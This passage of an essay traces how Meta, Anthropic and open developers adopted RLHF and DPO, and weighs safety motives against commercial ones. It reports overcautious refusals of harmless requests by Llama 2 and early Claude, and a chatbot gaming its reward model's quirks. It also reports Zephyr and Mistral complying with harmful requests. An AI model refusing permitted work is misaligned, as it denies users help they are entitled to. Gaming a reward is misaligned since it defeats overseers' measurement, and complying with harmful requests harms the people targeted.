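In one version, the margin m was 1 for pairs rated "significantly better" and 0 for those rated "negligibly better". If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.0 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31 with no margin and about 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the two scores further apart. It improved accuracy slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall.

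Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a helpful answer can be unsafe, which makes it hard for a single model to learn both. For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers and chose the safest answer. Meta left out every pair where the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed people would also find safer answers better.

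Each reward model gives an answer a score between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, Meta used only one of the two scores for any given answer:

score = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score is below 0.15;

score = helpfulness score, in all other cases.

Touvron and colleagues published scores for some real answers, which show how the rule works. One answer, which the researchers treat as unsafe, explained in detail how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up. Another was a refusal to help a seller cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. A third, from a version trained on very little safety data, contained insulting jokes for a comedy roast.

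| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used if the prompt is tagged | Score used if it is not tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a Ponzi scheme | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Refuses to help cheat car buyers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Gives insulting jokes | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rewards depend heavily on which prompts Meta tags. If Meta had tagged the first two prompts, the refusal would earn 0.95 and the Ponzi explanation 0.21, so training would encourage refusals and discourage such explanations. Without the tags, the explanation earns more than the refusal, because both safety scores are above 0.15 and only helpfulness counts. The jokes score 0.05 either way.

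The threshold of 0.15 seldom penalised a good answer by mistake, but it let many unsafe answers to untagged prompts be scored on helpfulness alone. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. In a separate test, a threshold of 0.5 caught about 90% of unsafe answers.

Meta converted the chosen score with the formula log(score / (1 − score)), which turns 0.95 into about 2.9 and 0.21 into about −1.3. It then rescaled the results and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

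### Training the chatbot

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with these scores. For the first versions it used only rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the model to imitate it. The smaller models were also trained on the large model's best answers. The third version had become worse at rhyming, so Meta began adding the best answers from earlier versions to the training data. Towards the end, Meta also added reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI had used.

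Rejection sampling resembles OpenAI's FeedME, except that the answers are rated by a reward model, which can rate far more of them than people could. This partly supports Christiano's view that SFT on highly rated answers could provide much of the benefit of RLHF. The comparisons seem to have mattered more to Meta's early progress than the algorithm used to train on them.

Once the data existed, reinforcement learning for the largest model took only about 18 to 37 hours. Meta trained it for 200 to 400 steps, each lasting about 330 seconds.

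With Llama 2, about eight months after ChatGPT's launch, Meta had roughly what its leaders had asked for. In Meta's comparison on about 4,000 prompts, human evaluators preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the other 31.5% ties. The prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks, at which Llama 2 was weaker. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a review published when the model came out, also said the chat models seemed to be on ChatGPT's level.

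### How much of the work was for safety

Meta told the annotators who wrote example answers to risky prompts for Llama 2 to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. OpenAI had set the opposite priority for InstructGPT's training data. Over 350 people, including experts in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, also red-teamed Llama 2, trying to provoke it into harmful behaviour so that Meta could correct it. At first, each tester found about 1.8 prompts an hour that made the smallest model break the rules. After several rounds of correction, this fell to 0.45.

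The tuning also reduced toxic output. On ToxiGen, a test of hateful language about minority groups, about 25% of the answers from the largest base model were toxic, compared with 0.01% for its chat version. In a human evaluation with roughly 2,000 hostile prompts, Llama 2-Chat broke safety rules about as often as ChatGPT, or less often. Touvron and colleagues warn that this comparison probably favours their own models, because the raters applied Meta's content standards.

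Most of the data was still for helpfulness, with about 900,000 training samples compared with 100,000 for safety in Meta's experiment on the effects of safety data. Scialom told Latent Space that the team had to limit its scope and focused "mainly on helpfulness". A safety share of about 10% is compatible with brand safety being a secondary motive, and also with the team being sincerely concerned about misuse while its main job was to match ChatGPT.

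Meta's annotators covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. The instructions for written answers listed things to avoid, such as promoting crime or producing sexual content, under the heading of "negative user experience". These are the concerns of a company that runs social networks and has had to answer for what appears on them. Meta also tested whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and described the findings as marginal. That kind of misuse is more serious, but it is different from the problem of oversight that interested Christiano.

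Meta also gave up little helpfulness to make the model safer. In the experiment with different amounts of safety data, the model's average helpfulness score stayed level as its safety score rose. Touvron and colleagues think this was because they already had so much helpfulness data. A company with only a product motive could have done the same safety work, so the work does not show how much Meta would have given up for safety.

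Meta trained a Llama 2 model with 34 billion parameters but held it back because it lacked time to red-team it sufficiently. In Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Scialom explained that this model had scored worse on safety than the others, and the team didn't know whether the fault lay in the tuning or in the evaluation. The other sizes were ready, so the team decided not to spend up to three more weeks finding out. Meta put safety ahead of a complete product range, but the sacrifice was small because it avoided delaying the launch and people could still choose a larger or smaller Llama 2 model.

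Meta's decision to publish the base models is harder to reconcile with safety as the main motive, since anyone could take a model with no safety tuning and train it for any purpose. Scialom acknowledged this difficulty, saying that an open release demanded more care than a closed one, but that language models were not yet dangerous enough for Meta to keep them closed. Touvron and colleagues argue that openness lets more people find and fix the risks. That may be right, but it does not explain why Meta tuned the models.

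### Refusing to kill a script

Scialom said in the same interview that the two main complaints about Llama 2 after its release were that it was bad at writing code and that it was "too safe". He recalled a user asking how to kill a computer script and the model replying that killing was wrong.

Meta had measured this problem before the release. Touvron and colleagues tested versions of the model trained on different amounts of safety data. With more safety data, false refusals on ordinary prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05% (eight cases). On 210 harmless prompts written to include alarming words, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The model refused to suggest a "bomb drink" for a party, and it took "Christmas crack", a sweet, for an illegal drug. How serious the problem seemed to users would have depended on how often they used such words, which are common in programming.

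One cause was a technique Meta used to produce safe answers quickly. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, recorded the model's answer, and then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This sometimes made the model vague or made it refuse harmless questions. Meta therefore used the technique only on hostile prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. Scialom also blamed the default instructions Meta supplied with the chatbot, and said the model was better without them.

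Meta thus made some effort to limit false refusals, but released the model knowing that many remained. Scialom defended this choice by saying that nobody had openly released a chatbot on this scale before, so he preferred to start with one that was too safe and relax it later if necessary. A company worried about its reputation would do the same, especially if its lawyers had predicted that it would be blamed for any misuse. If Meta had cared only about making a popular product, it would probably have accepted more risk in exchange for fewer refusals. The false refusals are therefore fairly good evidence that something besides the product motive influenced Llama 2, and brand safety is the simplest explanation.

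Competition still pushed Meta to move quickly. Scialom said the team had "rushed so fast" from the first LLaMA to Llama 2 to gain visibility, and had therefore focused on ordinary language and neglected code.

### What changed with Llama 3

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, in July. Scialom told Latent Space that Meta built such a large model because it wanted the best one, and that it had spent a year and a half closing the gap with GPT-4.

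For Llama 3, the team extended the reasoning behind Llama 2's budget and started post-training with almost no human-written answers, because Scialom expected them to be worse than what Llama 2 could write. Llama 2 produced the examples for SFT, and people compared answers. Meta used those comparisons with DPO, a simpler form of preference tuning. When both answers to a programming question were bad, annotators could correct the better one so the model still had a good example to learn from.

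Scialom said that for Llama 3 the team had also worked on code, reasoning and languages other than English, which it had left out of Llama 2's annotation. This addressed the complaint about code and made preference tuning a general way to improve the model at whatever its users wanted.

One of the podcast's hosts said that RLHF had come from people worried about AI safety, but that developers now used it because it "produces a better model period". Scialom did not mention safety in his reply. He said the models were clearly superhuman at some kinds of writing, and "super useful". His answer was brief and the host's comment was leading, but Scialom was responsible for post-training at Meta, and the answer is consistent with his account of how Meta began using RLHF.

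## Anthropic: Claude held back, then sold

Anthropic had an assistant trained with RLHF months before ChatGPT's launch, and it gave safety as its reason for building one. Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader, founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. According to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. Anthropic is therefore the clearest exception to a purely commercial account of how preference tuning spread. But it went on to sell its chatbot, Claude, and raise billions of dollars. It may have had different reasons for developing the method and for selling a chatbot, and the evidence of a safety motive is much better for the first decision.

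### A laboratory for alignment

In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues argued in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that language models had become capable enough for researchers to work directly on aligning general-purpose AI. They defined an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. They shared the worry that extremely capable systems would pose quite different problems, but thought the best preparation was to align current models and then study how well the methods worked as models grew. They wrote that even persistent failure would be useful, because it would be a persuasive argument for more caution in building and releasing larger models. Their interest in that result suggests that Anthropic did not care only about sales.

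Askell and colleagues also measured the alignment tax, the loss of ability that Ouyang and colleagues later reduced in InstructGPT. Askell's team had not yet used RLHF. They wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 imaginary conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and tested models with and without it. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a language test, it slightly lowered scores at every model size. They warned that stronger interventions might still reduce ability.

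Anthropic also compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to rank answers. When quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, the ranking models were much better at identifying the better answer. When an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or fails, the two methods differed little. This gave Anthropic a technical reason to expect more from preference tuning than from SFT, a year before Christiano and Habryka argued about the subject. Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, however, so the experiment doesn't settle their argument.

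### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic published its full RLHF pipeline in April 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The pipeline used two separate sets of comparisons between answers. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any task involving text and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful answer. Anthropic then trained the model to prefer the other one.

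| Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to behave as if they had seen a prompt with example conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several answers, as judged by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly every week for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Harmlessness made up about 27% of Anthropic's comparisons, compared with about 10% of the training samples in Meta's experiment with Llama 2. Anthropic had no product reputation to protect, so brand safety doesn't easily explain such a large share. However, nearly all the harmlessness data came from the first batch, after which Anthropic concentrated on helpfulness.

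Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, and some early chatbots recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because refusing is easier to learn than helping. "I can't answer that" is a safe reply to any hostile prompt, while a helpful reply has to suit the question. Their data made the problem worse because crowdworkers always chose the more harmful answer, so conversations deteriorated and the data contained few good responses to harmful requests. The researchers wanted the model to behave like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. As a partial remedy, they used more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

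RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters much worse at standard tests, a loss known as an "alignment tax". The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better than their untuned versions on most of these tests when given only a question, and about as well when they also saw worked examples. RLHF also improved the programming of models that Anthropic had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". Like the InstructGPT team, they were offering other companies a way to make models safer without making products worse.

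Some of the experiments are harder to explain by commercial motives. The researchers divided the comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a chatbot against the first reward model and checked its answers with the second. The scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model rated the answers more highly than the second did, because the chatbot had started to exploit peculiarities of the first model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, which matters for using this kind of training on more capable systems.

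The researchers also found cases where the reward model was badly wrong. On a question about American presidential elections, it scored a detailed explanation with subtle mistakes far above an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues warned that human feedback stops penalising errors once they become subtle enough, which is the problem that concerned Christiano. They published their helpfulness data and argued that companies should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly. They feared that safety would suffer if alignment became a competitive advantage, and that firms would use these techniques to make products more engaging or persuasive. They did all this seven months before ChatGPT launched, which is good evidence that concern about much more capable AI was a real motive.

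### Replacing annotators with written principles

Human judgements of harm are slow to collect, and a developer has to collect new ones whenever it changes what it wants the model to do. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed how to train a model without them. Their method starts with a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution, and a model that has been trained with RLHF only to be helpful. The paper came out in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT, so the work must have begun before the launch.

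In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the helpful model recommended an app. The researchers asked it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it replied that hacking is an invasion of privacy. They then asked it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the hacking. They did this four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They used 182,831 hostile prompts, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a model, and obtained about 730,000 rewritten answers. They then used SFT to train a base model to imitate these answers, along with ordinary helpful answers that a model had also written.

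In the second stage, a model takes the place of the human annotators. The newly trained chatbot writes two answers, A and B, to a hostile prompt. Another model reads them with one of the principles, such as a request to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, and gives a probability that each is better. If it gives A 70% and B 30%, the loss used to train the reward model is

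loss = −0.7 × log(sigmoid(r_A − r_B)) − 0.3 × log(sigmoid(r_B − r_A)).

This loss is smallest when A's score is about 0.85 higher than B's, because sigmoid(0.85) is about 0.7. If the researchers had recorded only that A won, training would have kept pushing the two scores apart. They found that using the probabilities worked much better. They combined the model's harmlessness judgements, which were based on the written principles, with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

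The method addressed the safety problem of supervising AI systems that people can no longer judge unaided. Bai and colleagues wanted to develop ways for AI to help with this before such systems existed, though they acknowledged that automation could also obscure how decisions were made. Writing the principles down was partly a remedy for this, since nobody can work out what a developer wanted by reading tens of thousands of human choices. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that a company could present such principles to Congress, so they might also help with compliance.

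The method also saved money and time, because changing the principles required no new human judgements of harm. It was also meant to improve the product by ending evasive answers. According to Bai and colleagues, the resulting chatbot was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than an equally helpful model trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer explanations to evasive replies, whereas many of the judgements used to train the older model had probably rewarded evasion. When overtrained, the new chatbot became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

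### Why Claude stayed private

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo's *TIME* profile, *Inside Anthropic*, says that the company, which then had about 50 employees, had just finished training Claude that summer. Amodei knew that a release could bring Anthropic fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences. The accounts differ by a few months, perhaps because one refers to an earlier version, but both put Claude's training well before ChatGPT's launch.

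Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed Claude's release by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was or whether it wanted to start a race. NDTV reports that he returned to the concern about a race on a podcast in February 2026, saying an early release could have pressured other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision to wait "very commercially expensive".

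Anthropic gave up a lot by holding Claude back in the summer of 2022, but it could not have known how much at the time. Even OpenAI's employees badly underestimated the audience for ChatGPT a few months later. The delay was probably still a real sacrifice, because a start-up with about 50 people had good reason to want the attention and investment that an impressive chatbot might bring.

Anthropic and its chief executive gave all these explanations after ChatGPT's success, when the company had an interest in describing its late launch as restraint. The April 2022 paper does confirm that Anthropic had a working assistant by then. But the delay did not prevent a race. If anonymous accounts given to the press are right, OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because it had heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot.

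Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. *Core views on AI safety*, published that month, attributes the timing to the best publicly available systems having come closer to matching Claude. While Claude was much better than any public system, releasing it might have shown competitors what was possible and encouraged them to hurry. After ChatGPT, one more chatbot would make less difference. This reasoning is consistent with wanting to avoid a race, but ChatGPT's launch did not make Claude safer. If uncertainty about safety had also held Claude back, Anthropic must have resolved it through its own research or come to accept more risk.

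ChatGPT narrowed the gap and proved there was a market, so either a cautious company or a purely commercial one might have launched in early 2023. The narrower gap explains why Anthropic thought a release would do less harm, but not why it wanted to sell a chatbot at all.

### The case for selling it

Amodei told Fortune that when the founders started Anthropic, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". *Core views on AI safety* explains why they would need a lot of it. The essay argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that methods such as Constitutional AI work only on large models. Researchers therefore need access to the most advanced systems, inside an organisation that prioritises safety. The essay does not say that sales should fund this, but large models need funding, and a company without customers would eventually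 struggle to find investors.

Investors paid for almost everything at first. By September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million and an operating loss of $551 million for 2023, and revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion for 2024. Revenue covered about 7% of operating costs in 2023 and 11% in 2024. In those years Claude was more useful for persuading investors that Anthropic had a future than for funding research directly. The argument that sales pay for safety research fits the first half of 2026 better, when revenue was about $16.3 billion and the operating loss was $693 million. These figures don't show how much of the money went to safety.

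Anthropic also hoped to influence other developers. It wrote that if alignment research makes models more valuable, its success may encourage other companies to invest in safety. On the same grounds, it defended RLHF against people in the safety community who doubted that such a profitable technique was safety research. It added that Constitutional AI would have been impossible without RLHF. In an interview reported in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic's commercial success followed from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. If he is right, a company would train its models in much the same way for safety as for profit, so Anthropic's tuning of Claude after it had customers is weaker evidence of its motives than its earlier research.

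In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views on AI safety*, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it didn't discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees. He thought they would all face strong pressure to speed up AI development, and that a claim to resist it needed much more justification. He also wanted to know how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. Other critics accuse Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then releasing models that did. On this view, a sincere concern about safety led Anthropic's founders to create another competitor in the AI race.

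Anthropic had answered part of this criticism in the essay. It accepted that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the best ones. It said it generally did not publish work that would make AI more capable, and planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. This reply explains why a company worried about catastrophe might build and sell powerful models, but it doesn't answer Matuschak's main objection, because the same argument would justify almost any release by a company that considered itself more careful than its rivals.

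### Refusals after the release

Once Anthropic began selling Claude, the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness became a commercial problem. Users complained that Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, refused harmless requests. Anthropic had used Constitutional AI to train the chatbot to explain its refusals, but an explanation did not help users whose requests were harmless.

When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused unnecessarily. It said the new models understood requests better and were much less likely to refuse harmless ones. This improvement does not show that commercial pressure had changed the company's priorities, although the risk of losing customers to less cautious chatbots would have been reason enough to make it. Anthropic's researchers had already treated excessive caution as a fault in April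 2022, when the company had no customers. Accepting more harmful answers in exchange for fewer refusals would be stronger evidence of a change in priorities, but Anthropic attributed the improvement to better understanding.

### How independent Anthropic was

Anthropic's founders were already familiar with RLHF when they started the company. *Core views on AI safety* says that members of the founding team led the training of GPT-3. Amodei also co-wrote the 2017 paper with Christiano and Leike, and the 2019 paper on GPT-2. The April 2022 paper thanks Christiano and Leike for comments on a draft. Anthropic is therefore good evidence of what people who already believed in the method did when they could set a company's priorities, but weak evidence that concern about safety would have led a company without such people to adopt preference tuning. Habryka left Anthropic out of his own comparison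 of laboratories for much the same reason.

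## Mistral, Hugging Face and xAI: preference tuning outside the safety-minded companies

Anthropic's founders brought RLHF with them from OpenAI. Most of the groups that took up preference tuning in 2023 had no such history, and several said little about safety. The method's usefulness alone could explain why it spread. But these developers may have copied a well-known method without knowing which parts of it worked, so that explanation depends on whether they had evidence that preference tuning improved their models.

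### The first open attempts

EleutherAI, a collective that publishes language models, had a research group called CarperAI that wanted to train an open model with RLHF. CarperAI announced that Scale AI, Hugging Face and others would help, and called RLHF essential for making language models both useful and safe enough for the public. It cited InstructGPT as the example to follow and did not mention ChatGPT, which suggests it made the plan before November 2022. If so, some developers outside the large companies wanted to use RLHF before chatbots had a mass market, though they had yet to release a model.

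More than 13,500 volunteers in the OpenAssistant project built a public dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). They wrote prompts, answered them in the role of the assistant and ranked one another's answers. They were unpaid but earned points on a leaderboard.

The project's leaders said ChatGPT had shown that training on human preferences made language models much easier to use and drove their rapid adoption. They also wanted researchers outside a few rich laboratories to be able to study alignment, which they called one of the most crucial research areas of the time. Their guidelines asked for answers that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and "safety-aware", and told volunteers to refuse requests for illegal content.

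OpenAssistant's results gave other developers only a modest reason to copy it. The team compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On a chatbot ranking that uses Elo ratings, as chess does, the RLHF version scored 1068 and the SFT version 979. That gap implies the RLHF version would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. On a programming test, however, it scored 0.15 to the SFT version's 0.20, and on two other tests the versions were almost level. Kilcher and colleagues suspected their data was the problem. They had trained their reward model on rankings of human-written answers, whereas OpenAI had ranked answers from the model it was training.

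In April 2023 Stability AI, a company best known for generating images, released StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot that CarperAI had trained. It announced this as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. The developers started from Vicuna, an open imitation of ChatGPT, and followed the pipeline in OpenAI's 2020 and 2022 papers. They took the comparisons for the reward model from three existing datasets:

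| Source of the comparisons | Number |
|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences, on subjects from cooking to philosophy | 348,718 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 160,800 |
| OpenAssistant | 7,213 |

Almost a third of the comparisons therefore came from Anthropic, so StableVicuna got some training against harmful answers. This is weak evidence that Stability AI was concerned about safety, since the data was free and there were few alternatives. The company attributed the success of recent chatbots to SFT and RLHF together, and said that most open models did not use RLHF because it was so complex.

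### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Most open developers in early 2023 used a cheaper method to make chatbots, collecting answers from one of OpenAI's models and using SFT to train a smaller model to imitate them.

Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) showed how little instruction tuning could cost. The researchers had text-davinci-003 write and answer instructions, producing 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples in three hours on eight high-end chips, for less than $100. Vicuna followed at the end of March. Its developers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online, and put the training cost at about $300.

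These prices help explain why open developers relied on SFT. Alpaca and Vicuna were trained to imitate answers from text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, which had themselves gone through RLHF. They therefore picked up some of the habits that OpenAI's annotators had rewarded, without their developers paying for the annotation. This makes their low cost weaker evidence than it appears for Christiano's view that a chatbot without RLHF could have done nearly as well as ChatGPT, and it does not show that preference tuning was unnecessary.

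Developers who wanted their own preference data could also replace the annotators with a model. Stanford CRFM's *AlpacaFarm* (May 2023) used models such as GPT-4 to compare answers as people would, at one forty-fifth of the cost of crowdworkers, and aimed to make research on RLHF affordable. This did not remove the complexity that Stability AI had complained about.

### Preference tuning without reinforcement learning

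A week later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), by a group mostly at Stanford, introduced a much simpler method called DPO. It trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

DPO has the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. For any reward r, mathematicians can write down the ideal model for this goal. It gives each answer the probability

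P_ideal = P_start × e^(r/β) / Z,

where P_start is the answer's probability under the starting model and β is the strictness of the penalty for drifting. Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. It is very expensive to estimate, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the model:

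r = β × log(P_ideal / P_start) + β × log Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts the annotators' choices, uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out. This leaves a loss that a developer can calculate from the probabilities of two language models:

loss = −log(sigmoid(β × log(new_c / start_c) − β × log(new_r / start_r))).

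Here new_c and start_c are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the answer the annotator chose, and new_r and start_r are the probabilities they give to the rejected answer. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Training lowers the loss by raising the first logarithm relative to the second. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

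Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer 20 times as likely and the rejected one a fifth as likely, the logarithms multiplied by β are about 0.30 and −0.16. The difference is 0.46, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of about 61%, and the loss falls to about 0.49.

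The loss also gives more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly than to pairs it already ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

With DPO, the developer doesn't have to train a reward model or generate and score new answers. The developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons and needs only the model in training and a frozen copy of the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists lower complexity and more stable training as DPO's main advantages. A team that could run SFT could now run preference tuning with much the same skills.

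In the original experiments, DPO also worked at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. When models summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the other algorithm's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to that algorithm's 58% of the time. The team also could not get a publicly available RLHF model trained on Anthropic's dialogues to do better than an untuned base model, so outsiders could follow OpenAI's recipe and still gain little from it. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but their failure is consistent with OpenAssistant's mixed results.

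The experiments used models of at most six billion parameters, so in May 2023 nobody knew whether DPO would work on large ones. DPO also didn't make comparisons cheaper to collect. Hugging Face addressed that problem by using comparisons from GPT-4.

### Zephyr

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open models. In October 2023 its researchers released Zephyr, a chatbot built on a 7-billion-parameter base model from the French company Mistral. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching et al., 2023) describes a pipeline with no human annotators. The researchers first trained the model with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They took their preference comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which four models had answered each of 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 had rated the answers. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and picked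 one of the other three at random as the rejected one.

Their training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 chips, or at most 64 chip-hours. In 2020, OpenAI had used about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on the larger of its summarisation models, which was of similar size. Faster chips account for some of the difference.

The team also tested whether preference tuning was worth adding by training the base model in four ways and scoring each version on two benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003.

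| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the highest-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36, while the gain on AlpacaEval was too small to distinguish from chance. After more training, the final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2-Chat, which was ten times its size and trained with more than a million human comparisons collected by Meta, scored 6.86.

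Christiano suggested that SFT on highly rated answers could come close to RLHF, which Habryka doubted. The third row of the table shows that this SFT made the model worse in this experiment, although DPO with the same ratings improved it. This favours Habryka, but it is one experiment on a small model. In the same comparison of chatbots, WizardLM, a 70-billion-parameter model trained by imitation alone, scored 7.71 on MT-Bench and beat both Zephyr and Llama 2-Chat.

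All these scores are less reliable because GPT-4 both rated the answers that Zephyr learned from and graded Zephyr itself. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to wordy answers and to models trained on its own output. Zephyr's scores may therefore have risen partly because it learned to produce the kind of answers GPT-4 rates highly. Still, a developer in late 2023 who wanted to rank higher on the public leaderboards had a good reason to copy the method, whether or not higher scores meant a better model for users.

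The Zephyr researchers called themselves the "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy" team, borrowing the first three words from Anthropic, but they worked mainly on helpfulness. They wrote that they had not considered safety, such as whether the model produced harmful output or illegal advice, and left this for future research. When they asked Zephyr to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

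Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* credits "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets" with a higher MT-Bench score and more helpful answers, and warns that Zephyr is therefore likely to produce problematic text if asked. One version of the card limits the model to educational and research use, but another that Hugging Face published does not.

The "in-built alignment" that the team removed was only partly safety training. The data consisted of answers from other companies' chatbots and carried over their habits. Tunstall and colleagues found that their first version would begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences" even when asked how to clean a car. They filtered out such answers to make the model more helpful. Much of what they removed may have been pointless caution of the kind that Meta and Anthropic also tried to reduce. But the card's warning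 shows that the team released the model knowing that it would also comply with harmful requests.

### Mistral

Former employees of Google and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. In September it released its first model, Mistral 7B, by posting a download link on Twitter. It also offered an "Instruct" version, tuned to follow instructions. Tunstall and colleagues list this version in one comparison as trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, but they leave the method blank in another comparison.

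According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the safety researcher Paul Röttger asked Mistral's model 178 questions and found that it would readily explain how to kill one's wife or discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Röttger mainly objected that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all. After he published the answers, Mistral added a note to its release page calling the Instruct model a quick demonstration of how easily others could tune the base model. Mistral wrote that the model "does not have any moderation mechanism" and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails.

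The model did refuse some requests. It explained in seven steps how to attack a woman in the street, but recommended a therapist when asked how to beat one's wife. If Mistral had trained it on answers from other chatbots, it may have learned a few of their refusals by accident.

Mistral defended openness on safety grounds, arguing that open models let public institutions and companies check AI systems for flaws and detect misuse. Dria's copy of the company's paper *Mistral 7B* describes an optional instruction that developers could put before the user's prompt to make a chatbot more careful. A business could turn this on only for its customers.

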